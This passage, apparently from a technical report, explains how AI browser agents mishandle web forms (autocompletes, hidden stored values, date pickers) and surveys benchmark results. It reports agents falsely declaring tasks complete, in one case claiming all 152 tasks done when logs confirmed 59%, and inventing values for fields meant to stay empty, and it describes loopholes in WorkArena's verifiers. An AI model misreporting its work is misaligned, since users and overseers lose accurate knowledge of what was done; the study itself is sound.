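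The tool's combobox type handles fewer controls than its name suggests. A copy of the tool's code on Glama, a directory of tools for AI agents, shows that this type calls a function that Playwright documents for the browser's own menus. The function fails on custom comboboxes. In *Playwright testing*, a thread on the Retool forum, a developer tries it on a field labelled "Headquarters (Country)", built with Retool's software for making business applications, and gets the error "Element is not a <select> element". The field had the combobox role, as the pattern requires, so the accessibility tree alone could not have prevented the attempt.

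The prompt in *Region4Web* tells the agent that dropdowns and autocompletes may need different actions. The agent should try select_option first and, if that fails, fill or click and observe the result. This order is sensible because a wrong select_option call usually raises an error and leaves the field unchanged. The second attempt is less safe. Filling the home-city box with "Porto" raises no error even when the agent has not chosen a place, so the agent has to know what to look for in the result, which the prompt does not explain.

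The result is also hard to observe, because an open list is a small change on a large page. In 2,350 recorded tasks on real websites, *Region4Web* counted an average of 2,473 elements per page. About three-quarters of the steps that stayed on one page added or removed less than 5% of its elements, and opening a dropdown is one such change. Region4Web divides each page into regions by purpose and uses a separate block to list elements that appear later, because merging them into an existing region could change that region's purpose. This should also make a new list of suggestions easier to find.

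Browser Use has one tool that reads a dropdown's options and another that selects one. For autocompletes, Glama's copy of the Browser Use *system prompt* instructs the agent that, if the page changes after it types, it should consider whether it has to pick an option. This addresses the most common omission, failing to pick a suggestion, but it works only if the suggestions have loaded by the time the agent looks.

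### Three places called Porto

Ines lives in Porto, Portugal. There are also Portos in Corsica and the Spanish province of Zamora. Suppose the grant form lists all three, sorted by country. The field accepts only listed places and stores nothing unless one is chosen.

A correct sequence is:

1. Click the home-city box, e8.
2. Type "Porto". If no list appears within a few seconds, empty the box and type the word again one key at a time.
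3. Request a new list of controls once the suggestions have arrived.
4. Compare the suggestions with Ines's details and click the one in Portugal.
5. Request another list of controls and check the field.

After the third step, the agent's list contains:

```
- combobox "Home city" [expanded] [active] [ref=e8]: Porto
- listbox "Places" [ref=e41]:
  - option "Porto, Corsica, France" [ref=e42]
  - option "Porto, Portugal" [ref=e43]
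  - option "Porto, Zamora, Spain" [ref=e44]
```

The agent clicks e43. Clicking by name is safer than pressing Down Arrow twice, because a late reply from the server could change the order of the places between the two key presses. The field then reads:

```
- combobox "Home city" [active] [ref=e8]: Porto, Portugal
```

In one wrong sequence, the agent types "Porto" into e8 and clicks "Travel dates" without choosing an option from the list. The list closes, and the next observation contains `combobox "Home city" [ref=e8]: Porto`. This looks like a correctly filled text box, such as the one for Ines's name. If the field is required and the site checks it, an error message appears and the agent can return to the field. If the field is optional, the grants office receives no home city.

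In the other wrong sequence, the agent chooses too quickly. In a single batch, it types "Porto", waits two seconds, presses Down Arrow once and presses Enter. This works on any field where the right answer comes first, so it may have succeeded many times before. Here it selects the Porto in Corsica. The site shows no error, and the grants office records that Ines lives in France.

The box now reads "Porto, Corsica, France", so the agent can still catch the mistake if it rereads the field before submitting. It has to check the country as well as the city, because the box contains "Porto" after both wrong sequences.

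If the site labels all three options "Porto", the agent can't tell from the list which one to choose. It can try a more specific search, such as "Porto Portugal". If it still can't tell, it should ask Ines instead of taking the first one.

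## When the screen and the stored value disagree

The home-city box can show "Porto, Portugal" while the form sends the grants office a different city. This happens when an agent changes the text in the box without changing the stored value. Screenshots and accessibility trees contain mostly displayed values, so the form looks correctly filled.

### Text that never reaches the page's code

In React, the page's code holds the value of a controlled input in a variable, called its state, and React makes the box display whatever the state contains. According to React's reference page *&lt;input&gt;*, the developer must supply an `onChange` function that copies every edit into the state. Without that copying, React undoes each keystroke.

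Suppose the grant form's name box is a controlled input with an empty state. When Ines types "I" herself:

1. The browser puts the letter in the box and fires an input event.
2. React calls `onChange`.
3. `onChange` saves "I" in the state.
4. React redraws the box with the saved "I".

An agent's typing tool might instead run a script that writes "Ines Duarte" straight into the box:

1. The box displays "Ines Duarte".
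2. The browser fires no input event. As MDN's *Element*, a reference page on this event, explains, the event follows a user's actions and does not fire when a script sets the value.
3. `onChange` does not run, so the state is still empty.
4. If the site builds its payload from the state, it sends `name=`. If React redraws the box first, it can also erase the text.

If the site uses the browser's ordinary form submission, which reads the value in the box, the grants office may still receive the right name. The same mistake can therefore be harmless on one site and submit a blank on another.

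In *Trigger change event after changing input value using javascript*, a thread on the forum of the charting company Plotly, a user describes a script that set a box on a demonstration page to 4 and then fired a change event. The table that depended on the box did not change, and when the user clicked elsewhere, the box went back to 3.

Firing an event from a script can fail because React tracks the input's value. The web developer Rylan explains that React replaces the browser's function for setting that value with its own, which can break inputs that testing tools operate. React's version records the text the script writes, so when the event arrives, there is no difference between the input and the record, and React ignores the event. A script can avoid this by setting the value with the browser's original function and then firing an input event. Real keystrokes don't cause the problem.

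This fault has affected Cursor, a widely used AI code editor. In *Cursor Browser (Browser Tab) doesn't work well with React Input*, a user reports that the agent in version 2.0.64, built on 6 November 2025, could not get past forms in React apps. The `browser_type` tool put text in the field, but the submit button usually stayed disabled until the user typed something by hand. Someone replied that this was a known limitation and that the tool did not trigger `onChange`. A later poster complained that several updates had not fixed it.

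The disabled button at least showed that something was wrong. If the button is always active and the field is optional, the same fault means the agent can submit the form with that field blank and get no warning.

People have had similar trouble with their browsers' autofill. WebKit Bugzilla (2023), the bug tracker for the engine behind Safari, describes sites that listened only for input events, while autofill fired a change event. Users had to type an extra character and delete it before the site registered their password. An agent with a keyboard tool can try the same workaround.

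### An identifier left over from an earlier choice

An autocomplete often keeps two values by design. *Autocomplete*, the documentation for the MUI library's version, describes the selected value and the text in the box as two isolated states. The selected value can be a bare number, as in the grant form's home-city field.

The visible text and the stored value can stop matching when someone edits the text after choosing an option. The example code in *Autocomplete*, from the older library jQuery UI, has a visible box for a project's name and a hidden one for its identifier. Highlighting an option changes the visible name, but only selecting the option writes the identifier. The code doesn't clear the identifier when someone later types something else.

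In *jQuery UI Autocomplete with hybrid text/id search*, a thread on the jQuery forum, a developer reported that when users chose an option and then typed different text, the server received the identifier of the earlier choice. A site could use the library's change event to clear the identifier. According to jQuery UI's *Autocomplete Widget*, the event carries a null item if the user selected nothing from the menu. The developer tried this event but could not make it work with the rest of their code.

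An agent is most likely to cause this error while correcting another one. Suppose it chooses the Porto in Corsica, notices the word "France" and replaces the text with "Porto, Portugal" without choosing from the list. The box now shows the right city, but the hidden number still refers to the Porto in Corsica. An agent should therefore choose an option from the list again whenever it corrects an autocomplete field.

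### Choices that are still drafts

The travel dates can go wrong in a similar way. Until the agent presses Apply, the calendar shows the draft range, but the form still holds the last range the agent applied.

With text boxes, it is less obvious when a value is committed. The browser fires input events while someone types, but according to MDN, it fires the change event only when the user commits the value, for example by leaving the box. A site that checks or reformats an answer on the change event won't do so until then.

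Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, examined WorkArena, a benchmark in which agents fill in forms on the business software platform ServiceNow. WorkArena adds a script to each form that listens for change events in fields outside the task. Abrich's test program filled in one such field last and checked, just before submission, whether the script had registered the change. The script had registered it in all four runs with drop-down menus, but in none of the eight with text boxes or fields that link to another record. Abrich thinks this is because a menu fires the event as soon as someone picks an option, while the other fields fire it only when the cursor leaves.

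### The city and the dates, before and after an error

In the table, an agent makes one mistake in each field and then corrects it, at first only on the screen. The place numbers for Corsica (2291) and Porto are invented. For the dates, the agent has applied a range that ends a day early.

| Moment | Displayed value | Stored value | Payload if the agent pressed Submit now |
|---|---|---|---|
| City: wrong option chosen | Porto, Corsica, France | 2291 | city_id=2291 |
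| City: text retyped, no option chosen | Porto, Portugal | 2291 | city_id=2291 |
| City: right option chosen | Porto, Portugal | 7714 | city_id=7714 |
| Dates: wrong range applied | 4–8 May 2027 | 2027-05-04 and 2027-05-08 | start=2027-05-04, end=2027-05-08 |
| Dates: right range highlighted, Apply not pressed | 4–9 May 2027, in the open calendar | 2027-05-04 and 2027-05-08 | start=2027-05-04, end=2027-05-08 |
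| Dates: Apply pressed | 4–9 May 2027 | 2027-05-04 and 2027-05-09 | start=2027-05-04, end=2027-05-09 |

In the second and fifth rows, the displayed value is what Ines wanted, but the payload is wrong. The site accepts both payloads because Corsica is a valid place and 8 May is a valid date.

### Preset answers

The "Previously funded?" field is preset to No, and its displayed and stored values agree, so comparing them won't expose a wrong answer. An agent that checks only the fields it has changed will miss this one. People also overlook questions with preselected answers.

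The agent cannot treat every preset answer as an error either. Abrich deliberately left out part of the work in 93 WorkArena runs, and in nine of them the saved record was correct anyway because the omitted field already held the requested value. The agent has to compare each preset with what the user would answer. For the funding question it needs to know about Ines's 2023 grant, and if it doesn't, it should ask her.

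### Values that change when the agent leaves the field

Some sites rewrite an answer as soon as the user leaves the field, often changing only the notation. The browser's own date field, for example, displays a date in the local style but always stores it as year, month and day, as MDN's *&lt;input type="date"&gt; HTML attribute value* explains. The grants office would receive `2027-05-04` whether the screen displayed 04/05/2027 or 05/04/2027.

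An agent can enter the wrong date by typing it in the wrong format. Chrome for Developers' *Quick FAQs on input[type=date] in Google Chrome* says that Chrome takes the format of this field from the operating system's settings. If an agent types 04/05/2027, the field stores 4 May on a computer with Portuguese settings and 5 April on one with American settings. Ines may live in Portugal while her agent runs in a hosted browser with American settings. The field shows its expected format in grey before anyone types, so the agent can check the format before entering the date.

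Custom fields can also change other answers just after the agent has typed them correctly. If the grant form asked for a budget, Ines might write 1.500 for one thousand five hundred euros, as people do in Portugal. A field that treats the point as a decimal separator would turn this into €1.50. A phone field built for ten-digit American numbers could drop the last digits of +351 912 345 678.

A browser can also display text that it does not return to scripts. In *Proposal*, the browser developer josepharhar (2020) gives the example of a number box in which someone has typed "1234ee". The box displays those characters, but a script that reads its value gets an empty string. josepharhar proposed a new property that would return the typed text, then dropped the idea after other developers raised privacy and compatibility objections.

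### Answers lost or reused between pages

Many long forms span several pages. When the browser loads a new page, anything the previous page's scripts held in memory is lost unless the site has saved it elsewhere.

WorkArena's grader lost data in this way. Its script kept a record of changes to unrequested fields in the page's memory, which was cleared when submitting the form loaded a new page. When the grader checked only after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which Abrich's program had filled an extra field. Abrich then made a copy of the grader that also saved the record in the browser's storage, which survives a page load. The copy rejected all 12 runs with an extra field and accepted all 12 correct ones.

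A form can lose answers for the same reason. Suppose the grant form had three pages, and the agent went back from the third to the first to correct the home city. If the site had kept the project summary only in the second page's memory, the summary would be gone, but the agent's notes would still list it as entered.

When someone returns to a page with the back button, the browser often restores the contents of a form, but according to MDN this fires no input event. The box may then display the old answer while the page's code still holds the starting value.

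Sites also reuse answers deliberately. *Question pages*, part of the British government's guidance on designing forms, advises against asking for the same information twice and suggests filling in the earlier answer or offering it as an option. This saves work, but an old answer can be out of date. If Ines had lived in Lisbon in 2023 and the fund copied her home city from that year's application, the agent would find the field already filled in with the wrong city.

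### Read-back

Read-back means checking what a control or form holds after an action. A careful version has six steps:

1. Enter the value, and press Apply or choose the option if the control requires it.
2. Leave the field, so that the site can reformat, reject or restore the value. If a list is still open, close it first, because the Tab key can select the highlighted option, as it does in jQuery UI's widget.
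3. Read the displayed value from a new observation.
4. Read the stored value or the payload, if the tools allow it.
5. Compare the result with the user's instructions. The agent's notes are a worse standard because they may repeat its mistake.
6. Compare every answer again on the review page, including those the agent did not touch. If the form has no review page, do this just before pressing Submit.

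An agent should compare the displayed and stored values by meaning. A program that compares the characters would wrongly report a mismatch between "4 May 2027" and 2027-05-04, which are the same date.

The fourth step is the hardest. Grafana's *inputValue([options])* describes a test function that returns the value of the input element itself. On the controlled name box, it would return "Ines Duarte" while React's state was empty. Reading the page's HTML causes the opposite mistake. In *Issue with agent input*, another Cursor thread, the agent's text was visible, but the `value` attribute in the HTML did not contain it. A reply explained that this is normal and suggested reading the live value with a script. An agent that relies on the attribute might conclude that its typing had failed and enter the text again.

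An agent that can run JavaScript can come closer to the payload. React's reference page collects a form's answers with the browser's `FormData` function, and a script can call it without submitting anything:

```
Object.fromEntries(new FormData(document.querySelector("form")))
```

For the second row of the table, the result would include `city_id: "2291"`, a number that appears in neither a screenshot nor the accessibility tree. The check still fails on sites that send their own state instead of the form's contents, and with the CodeMirror arrangement described earlier, which copies the editor's text into the form only at submission.

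| What the agent reads | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Screenshot | Hidden identifiers, the page's state, and anything outside the visible area |
| Accessibility tree | Hidden identifiers and the page's state |
| The box's live value | The page's state, and an identifier in a separate hidden box |
| `FormData` | Values that the site's code adds or replaces at submission |
| Review page | A wrong identifier, if the page repeats the typed text instead of looking up the place |

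*CI4A* (2026) proposes form components that give the agent their current stored values directly, along with a tool for setting them, but this only works on sites built with such components.

Researchers who control a test site can check the stored values directly. Abrich read the saved records through ServiceNow's programming interface. The hotel site in *WebPageBench* logs the number, name and country of the city that the application registered, with the start and end dates logged separately. GPT-5.6 Luna, running in the OpenManus harness, declared all 152 of the benchmark's tasks finished, but the logs confirmed 59%. The gap includes every kind of failure, not just those caused by hidden state.

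An agent that follows the six steps catches the date error on the grant form without any special tool. Once it closes the calendar, the button should return to "4–8 May 2027", which does not match Ines's instructions. An agent that takes its screenshot while the calendar is still open sees 4–9 May and moves on.

The city is harder to check. Closing the list changes nothing, and the box reads "Porto, Portugal" in every observation. An agent that runs the script gets only the number 2291, which it can't interpret without the site's list of places. It can choose the Portuguese option again and rerun the script. If the number changes to 7714, the earlier value was wrong and the new choice has replaced it. An agent that can't run JavaScript should still choose the option again and tell Ines that it could not check the stored city.

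## Success rates on single controls

Hidden place numbers and unapplied dates can make an agent fail on a single control. To measure how often agents fail, researchers give an agent a page built around one control and a short instruction, then have a program check the result.

In an early test of this kind, *WebSuite* (Li and Waldo, 2024) ran two agents eight times per task on a small site built from a common component library. Natbot read pages as text, while SeeAct also used screenshots. Both typed into a text box correctly every time, but neither set a slider correctly in 32 attempts. SeeAct also failed every time on a drop-down menu that natbot always got right. On the harder of two forms, natbot succeeded once in eight runs and SeeAct never did.

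Some of these failures were unrelated to the mouse. When the task was to show only orders from the USA, natbot searched the name column for "USA" instead of the country column. It also could not press a button that showed only an icon until Li and Waldo added an ARIA attribute.

### How ComponentBench tests a control

ComponentBench, which Guan and colleagues published in August 2026, is far larger. It covers 97 types of control in 14 families, with 30 tasks for each type, or 2,910 in all. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the tasks, split about evenly between easy, medium and hard, and Claude Code turned them into working web pages. Many pages contain little besides the control. Others add clutter, tight spacing or several copies of the control, as in the task with three nearly identical tables.

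A person then did every task twice, and the researchers kept the shorter recording. This confirmed that each task was possible and gave a human step count for comparison, where a step is one action such as a click, a drag or a text entry. The tasks took 2.7 steps and 4.8 seconds on average. When two more people repeated 278 of the tasks, step counts differed between people by about 5% on average.

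A program on each page checks the control's state and accepts only what the agent has committed. The target values do not appear in the DOM or the accessibility tree, so an agent cannot read the answer there.

As soon as the state is right, the page shows a success banner and the run ends. Otherwise the run continues until the agent has used 20 steps or ten minutes. A wrong commit does not appear to end the run. Guan and colleagues mention no such rule, and in one of their published cases the agent drags "Admin" instead of "Editor" into a list of assigned roles and then continues. In another case, the agent keeps declaring the task finished until its 20 steps run out.

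A pass therefore means that the agent reached the right state within the limit, possibly after several wrong ones. The agent does not have to notice a mistake or know when to stop, because the run ends automatically once the state is right. On the grant form, an agent can press Apply again after choosing the wrong dates, but nothing on the page confirms that these are the dates Ines wanted, and the agent cannot take back a submission.

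### The effect of what the agent sees

Guan and colleagues tested most of the models in four setups. In three of them, the model receives a screenshot with the accessibility tree, a screenshot with numbered boxes, or a screenshot alone, in which case it responds with coordinates. The fourth, Browser Use, adds a text version of the DOM to the screenshot and allows up to four actions per step.

The table gives the share of all 2,910 tasks that each pairing completed, in per cent:

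| Model | Accessibility tree | Numbered boxes | Screenshot only | Browser Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6 | 87.1 | 85.4 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 77.0 | 83.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7 | 73.5 | 63.3 | 87.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1 | 78.5 | 48.9 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1 | 74.7 | 77.1 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0 | 54.4 | 50.5 | 78.8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | not tested | not tested | 12.6 | not tested |

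GPT-5 mini's success rate was 34 points lower with screenshots alone than with the accessibility tree. The pages, the checks and the model were the same, so the drop was due entirely to what the model saw and how it could act. With the tree, GPT-5 mini did almost as well as the larger GPT-5.4 did with screenshots.

Browser Use's advantage comes partly from the rules, which let it take four actions per step and up to 80 per run, compared with 20 per run in the other setups.

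The best of the other three setups depends on the model. Numbered boxes raised GPT-5 mini's score by almost 30 points over plain screenshots but lowered GPT-5.4's by nearly 7. Guan and colleagues suggest that the boxes clutter the image for a model that can already click accurately.

Moderate page clutter also lowered the average success rate across the models, by 14.3 points with screenshots alone and by 0.2 points with the accessibility tree. On clean pages, GPT-5.4 succeeded 86.1% of the time with screenshots and 81.6% with the tree, but on moderately cluttered pages it succeeded 72.6% of the time with screenshots and 82.3% with the tree. Forms on real sites usually come with menus, help text and cookie banners, so the tree is probably the safer choice if the site declares its controls properly, as the well-known libraries behind Guan and colleagues' pages generally do.

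Success rates also depend on the type of control. On text and code editors, the models averaged 83.6% with Browser Use and 46.4% with screenshots. On dragging tasks, they averaged 29.7% with Browser Use and 72.1% with the accessibility tree, because Browser Use acts on page elements and cannot reproduce a real drag. A harness could therefore choose a method for each control instead of using one for the whole form.

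When models answer with coordinates, their scores can depend on the units they use. *PointerBench* (Sacco, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on pointing to a target in each of 1,500 screenshots. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 3.1% because it mostly answered on a scale from 0 to 1,000, although the prompt had specified pixels. Converting its answers to pixels raised the score to 78.1%. Guan and colleagues' harness made this conversion for the models that needed it.

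Agents were slower than a person even on the tasks they solved. The fastest pairing took 3.7 times as long, and the slowest, GPT-5 mini with screenshots, took 21.5 times as long. Gemini 3 Flash with Browser Use solved only 56.1% of the tasks in as few steps as the person had needed.

### Easy and hard controls

Agents did best on buttons, links, tabs and similar controls, with an average success rate of 91.6%. Checkboxes, radio buttons and switches averaged 86.3%, date and time controls 71.2%, and editors 61.9%. The lowest averages were 59.4% for sliders and other controls that need an exact position, and 47.7% for dragging.

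The *Model Comparison* page on ComponentBench's website lists an average success rate of 73.0% for comboboxes and autocompletes, with 89.1% for Browser Use, 78.2% for the accessibility tree, 68.5% for numbered boxes and 62.1% for screenshots. These four figures average 74.5%, and the page seems to come from an earlier run, so the true figure is probably about 73–75%. The paper gives no average for these controls, which are neither among its five hardest families nor among its three easiest.

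Single types vary more than families. The rates below are averages over six models and all four setups, so they include some weak pairings:

| Control | Agents' pass rate | Average human steps |
|---|---|---|
| Table columns that the user can resize | 24.4% | 1.7 |
| Movable divider between two panes | 38.3% | 1.3 |
| Range slider, with two handles | 39.9% | 1.9 |
| Rich-text editor | 40.7% | 4.9 |
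| Date-time range picker | 48.9% | 10.5 |
| Browser-supplied menu | 53.1% | 1.4 |
| Long list with lazy rendering | 56.7% | 3.3 |

Guan and colleagues count nine types of control that a person finishes in two steps or fewer but that agents complete less than 60% of the time. Eight involve dragging or exact positioning, and the ninth is the browser's built-in menu. Custom drop-down menus are not among the 15 hardest types, so agents did better on them than on the built-in menu.

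Guan and colleagues do not explain this result. Likely causes are the faults that agents encounter on the grant form's country menu, where screenshots can miss the open list and a click on an option can time out while the menu is closed.

### Sliders, calendars and text cursors

With a slider, an agent has to turn a number into a position. If the grant form had a budget slider from €0 to €5,000 on a track 250 pixels wide, each pixel would be worth €20. To request €1,480, the agent would have to release the handle exactly 74 pixels from the left end. Missing by five pixels would change the request by €100, and the site would accept the wrong amount without showing an error.

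A person dragging a slider watches the number change and stops at the right one, but an agent normally chooses where to release the handle before it starts, then looks at the result. In one of Guan and colleagues' cases, GPT-5.4 mini had to set a server-load bar about 100 pixels long to 42%. It found the right bar at once, but its nudges kept getting smaller, and it had moved the bar only from 15% to 28% when it ran out of steps.

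Tests that allow a single attempt produce lower scores. *DragOn* (Bout, Langevin and Riochet, 2026) showed models one screenshot and asked for the start and end points of a drag that would highlight text, select spreadsheet cells, resize an object or set a slider. Every leading model scored below 30% overall. A Qwen model that the researchers trained on their own examples beat all of them, which suggests that a shortage of training data is part of the problem.

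Agents can usually find a control more easily than they can set it correctly. *FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could put 23 types of control into an exact state with one action. On web pages, the best agent succeeded 32.8% of the time. The agents often located the right control but missed the part they had to operate. The models were old, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the results are more useful for showing where the difficulty lies than for judging current agents.

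An agent can often set a slider without dragging it. The browser's built-in slider responds to the arrow keys, so the agent can click near the right value and adjust it from the keyboard. Some sites also put a number box beside the slider, where the agent can type a value such as 1480 directly.

Calendars require precise clicks because the days are small and close together. A click one cell too far to the right selects the next day, which is also a valid date. Across the models and tests in PointerBench, accuracy averaged 10.7 points higher on the largest quarter of targets than on the smallest quarter. This may partly explain why success on date and time controls averaged 83.4% with Browser Use but 59.4% with screenshots alone.

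The date-time range picker also takes many steps. A person needs 10.5 steps to set two dates and two times, so an agent limited to 20 single actions has room for only a few corrections. Some of the failures behind the 48.9% may be runs that would have succeeded if the agent had been allowed more actions. The grant form's calendar only requires choosing two days and pressing Apply. Date ranges without times are not among the 15 hardest types, so they averaged at least 59%.

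In rich-text editors, agents found the toolbar but often failed to select the text to format, or lost the selection before they could use it. Newer models still have trouble pointing precisely at text. Claude Fable 5 had the best average in PointerBench, 83.2%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 81.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 77.7%. Fable 5 pointed to the right word 90.2% of the time and to the right character 70.4% of the time. No leading model exceeded 50% at placing the text cursor directly before, after or between words.

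This matters little when an agent types Ines's summary into an empty editor, but more if she asks it to correct one word in the middle of a finished paragraph, because the new text could end up inside a neighbouring word. Sacco and colleagues found that models place the cursor more reliably at the start of a line, and from there an agent can reach the word with the arrow keys.

### Why runs fail

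Guan and colleagues sorted the failed runs by cause in two ways. They used a program to analyse the action logs of 8,864 failures by five models in the three setups other than Browser Use, and they used GPT-5.4 to analyse the logs and screenshots of 2,752 failures by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

| Cause | What happens | Program, five models | GPT-5.4, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | The agent moves the right slider to the wrong value | 20.2% | no such category |
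| Lost transient state | A pop-up, selection or editing mode disappears before the agent has used it | 19.9% | 15.0% |
| Missing commit | The agent makes the right choice but does not confirm it | 11.6% | 20.0% |
| Wrong target | The agent operates a neighbouring item or the wrong copy of a control | 11.2% | 31.6% |
| Repetition | The agent repeats actions, and the log shows no clearer cause | 11.2% | 5.6% |
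| Missing procedure | The agent does not know a step that the control requires | 9.6% | 24.1% |
| Failed drag | The drag itself does not work | 4.3% | no such category |
| Wrong value | The agent aims for the wrong value | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Other or unclear | | 8.4% | 0.3% |

On the grant form, the list of places can close before the agent clicks "Porto, Portugal", which is a lost transient state. Entering dates without pressing Apply is a missing commit. Guan and colleagues illustrate a missing procedure with editable tables, where agents find the right row but lack the steps for switching it into editing mode.

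The two columns differ partly because GPT-5.4's categories did not include miscalibration or failed drags, so it counted those failures under other headings, which raised their percentages. GPT-5.4 also judged only one model, whose weaknesses may be unusual. The program started with an assumed cause for each type of control, such as miscalibration for sliders, and changed it only if the log contained evidence of another cause. Its 20.2% for miscalibration therefore depends partly on how many sliders the benchmark contains.

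Wrong values are rare in both columns, which agree more closely on this category than on any other. Agents mostly identified the right value but failed to get the control to hold it.

The failure labels for single runs are uncertain. Guan and colleagues described 20 failures in detail and had a separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, try to refute each description. The model confirmed 15 and relabelled five. In one apparent case of miscalibration, the agent had in fact kept changing a number in the wrong direction.

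Of all the failed runs, 55.8% ended with the agent repeating an action. Repetition was about equally common whatever the cause of failure, at 48–67% of the runs in each category, which suggests that it is a symptom rather than the main fault. For example, an agent that does not know how to open a table row for editing clicks on it again, and so does one whose pop-up keeps closing.

In one run, GPT-5.4 mini had to reorder a column of cards to match a reference panel. It misread the panel, concluded that the cards were already in order, and spent all 20 steps declaring the task complete. An instruction not to repeat itself would not have helped, because the agent needed to look at the panel again. The benchmark's rules kept the run going after the first declaration. On a real form, the agent would have stopped there and reported success, with no visible sign of the error.

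Repeated clicks that have no effect are a useful warning. A harness can count identical actions and, after the third, have the agent try another method or ask the user.

### How far the scores carry over to real forms

Two AI models wrote the ComponentBench pages, and these models may share habits that human developers do not. The controls come almost entirely from three libraries, whereas a real site may use a control that its own developers built and never tested with a keyboard. For both reasons, the scores are probably higher than agents would get on the web at large.

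Other features of the test could make the success rates too low. Guan and colleagues ran the GPT models through OpenAI's general chat interface instead of its tool for operating computers, and the screenshots did not show the mouse pointer.

The models are also older than the strongest ones available in December 2026. The closest thing to a newer result on the same kind of task comes from ComponentBench-Core, a set of 912 new and harder tasks. With screenshots alone, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 65.4% of them, compared with 60.9% for Gemini 3 Flash, which had completed 85.4% of the full set. Gemini 3 Flash with Browser Use reached 84.5%.

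Results on individual tasks vary between runs, even though the overall scores are stable. GPT-5 mini with screenshots passed 52.5% of a 278-task sample in each of two runs, but 17.3% of the tasks changed from pass to fail or the reverse. A developer who tests an agent once on a form therefore learns little about how reliably it handles that form.

Guan and colleagues leave open how well scores on single controls predict success on longer tasks. Small failure rates add up when a form has many controls, and long tasks also require planning and memory. On the *UI-CUBE* benchmark (2025), agents reached 68–87% of human performance on simple tasks but only 15–32% on complex workflows.

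## Success rates on whole forms

Early agents almost never completed a whole form. *FormFactory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, June 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 25 imitation forms such as grant applications and insurance claims. The forms had 11 fields on average, and each came with 50 sets of answers, which the model had to find in a document such as a résumé or a written description of the applicant.

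Each model received a screenshot of a page and output all its clicks and typing for that page at once, giving each click as pixel coordinates. A program carried out these actions and compared the result with the correct answers. On most types of field, the models clicked in the right place less than 10% of the time, and they completed less than 2% of the forms.

Planning a whole page at once made the test harder. The model never saw an open drop-down list, for example, so it had to guess where the right option would appear. Five of the six models never clicked correctly on drop-down fields.

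The models usually generated the right values. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the correct date 99.7% of the time but never clicked correctly on a date field. Li and colleagues also reported a "value" score, which reached 72.7% on whole forms. They counted a value as correct if it appeared anywhere in the model's output, even if the model did not enter it in the right field, so this score does not show what a grants office would have received.

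### Why scores fall on longer tasks

Later agents click far more accurately, but they still do much worse on long tasks than on short ones. The automation company UiPath measured the difference in *UI-CUBE*, published in November 2025. Its 136 simple tasks cover controls such as comboboxes and date pickers. Its 90 complex tasks include copying data into a loan application and filing an expense report in an imitation of the business software Concur. Agents acted through mouse coordinates and keystrokes, and a program checked the state of the application or a data file the agent submitted.

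| Who did the tasks | Simple tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use 4.0 | 66.7% | 9.5% |
| OpenAI's computer-use preview | 70.3% | 10.5% |
| UiPath's agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.6% | 11.9% |
| UiPath's agent with GPT-5 mini | 77.0% | 18.4% |
| UiPath's agent with GPT-5 | 84.8% | 19.4% |
| People new to the applications | 97.9% | 61.2% |

The agents' scores are averages over three screen resolutions, and poor results at the highest resolution lowered them considerably. Claude completed 89.0% of the simple tasks at the lowest resolution and 37.5% at the highest. UiPath's agent with GPT-5 completed 28.4% of the complex tasks on an ordinary 1080p screen.

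Agents' scores fall much further than people's from simple tasks to complex ones, and the length of the complex tasks could explain much of the drop. UiPath's researchers instead conclude from it that agents have fundamental limits in memory and planning. People needed an average of 5.6 steps for a simple task and 41.4 for a complex one. UiPath's agent with GPT-5 completed 84.8% of the simple tasks. If it had the same small chance of a fatal error at every step, it should have completed about 0.848^(41.4/5.6), or 30%, of the complex ones. It did worse than this, so it probably had other problems as well. For the other four systems, the same calculation predicts 5–14%, and they scored 9.5–18.4%. The estimate is rough because the tasks differ in more than length.

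Some of the difficulty had little to do with forms. People lost points for syntax errors on complex tasks that required answers in JSON, a strict data format. A single mistake in a sequence of more than 150 steps could also make them fail the whole task.

The agents' errors included clicking the right day number in the wrong month, "correcting" text they were supposed to copy, and inventing plausible values for fields that should have stayed empty. The agent in *Fara-1.5* (2026) instead asked the user when a required answer was missing.

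### Many correct steps, few finished tasks

The gap between success on single steps and success on whole tasks is also large in hospital paperwork. For *HEALTHADMINBENCH*, Bedi, Welch and colleagues (2026) built imitations of a patient-record system, two insurers' websites and a fax service. They worked with healthcare administrators to write 135 tasks, such as finding a diagnosis in a patient's record, entering it in an insurer's form and attaching the doctor's notes.

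Each task has about 13 subtasks on average, and an agent must pass all of them to complete the task. A program checks 1,177 of the 1,698 subtasks by inspecting the state of the sites. GPT-5.4 judges the other 521, which involve free text such as the reasons for an appeal. Bedi and colleagues tested this judge on 60 subtasks and found 93.3% agreement.

GPT-5.4, using OpenAI's computer-use system, passed 82.8% of the subtasks but completed only 26.7% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, using Anthropic's system, completed the most tasks, at 36.3%. If GPT-5.4's failures had been spread randomly over the subtasks, it would have completed about 9% of the tasks. The failures must have clustered in certain tasks, either because some tasks were much harder than others or because one early mistake led to several later ones.

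Claude passed 88.9% of the subtasks on completing forms, but only 70.7% of those on final actions such as submitting a form or sending a fax. The harness also made a large difference. In Bedi and colleagues' own harness, the same Claude model passed 23.4% of the form subtasks and completed 14.8% of the tasks.

Many failures began before the agent reached the form. An insurer's form might ask for a detail that the agent had not looked up, and agents rarely went back to the patient's record to find it. Agents often avoided downloading and uploading files, although many tasks required it. Bedi and colleagues gave the agents a place to keep notes, but the agents often failed to write down details they needed later.

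After training on 100 of the tasks, the openly released model Qwen 3.5 completed 40% of the other 35, up from 17% before training. With so few test tasks, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### Stuck on the first page, or unable to stop

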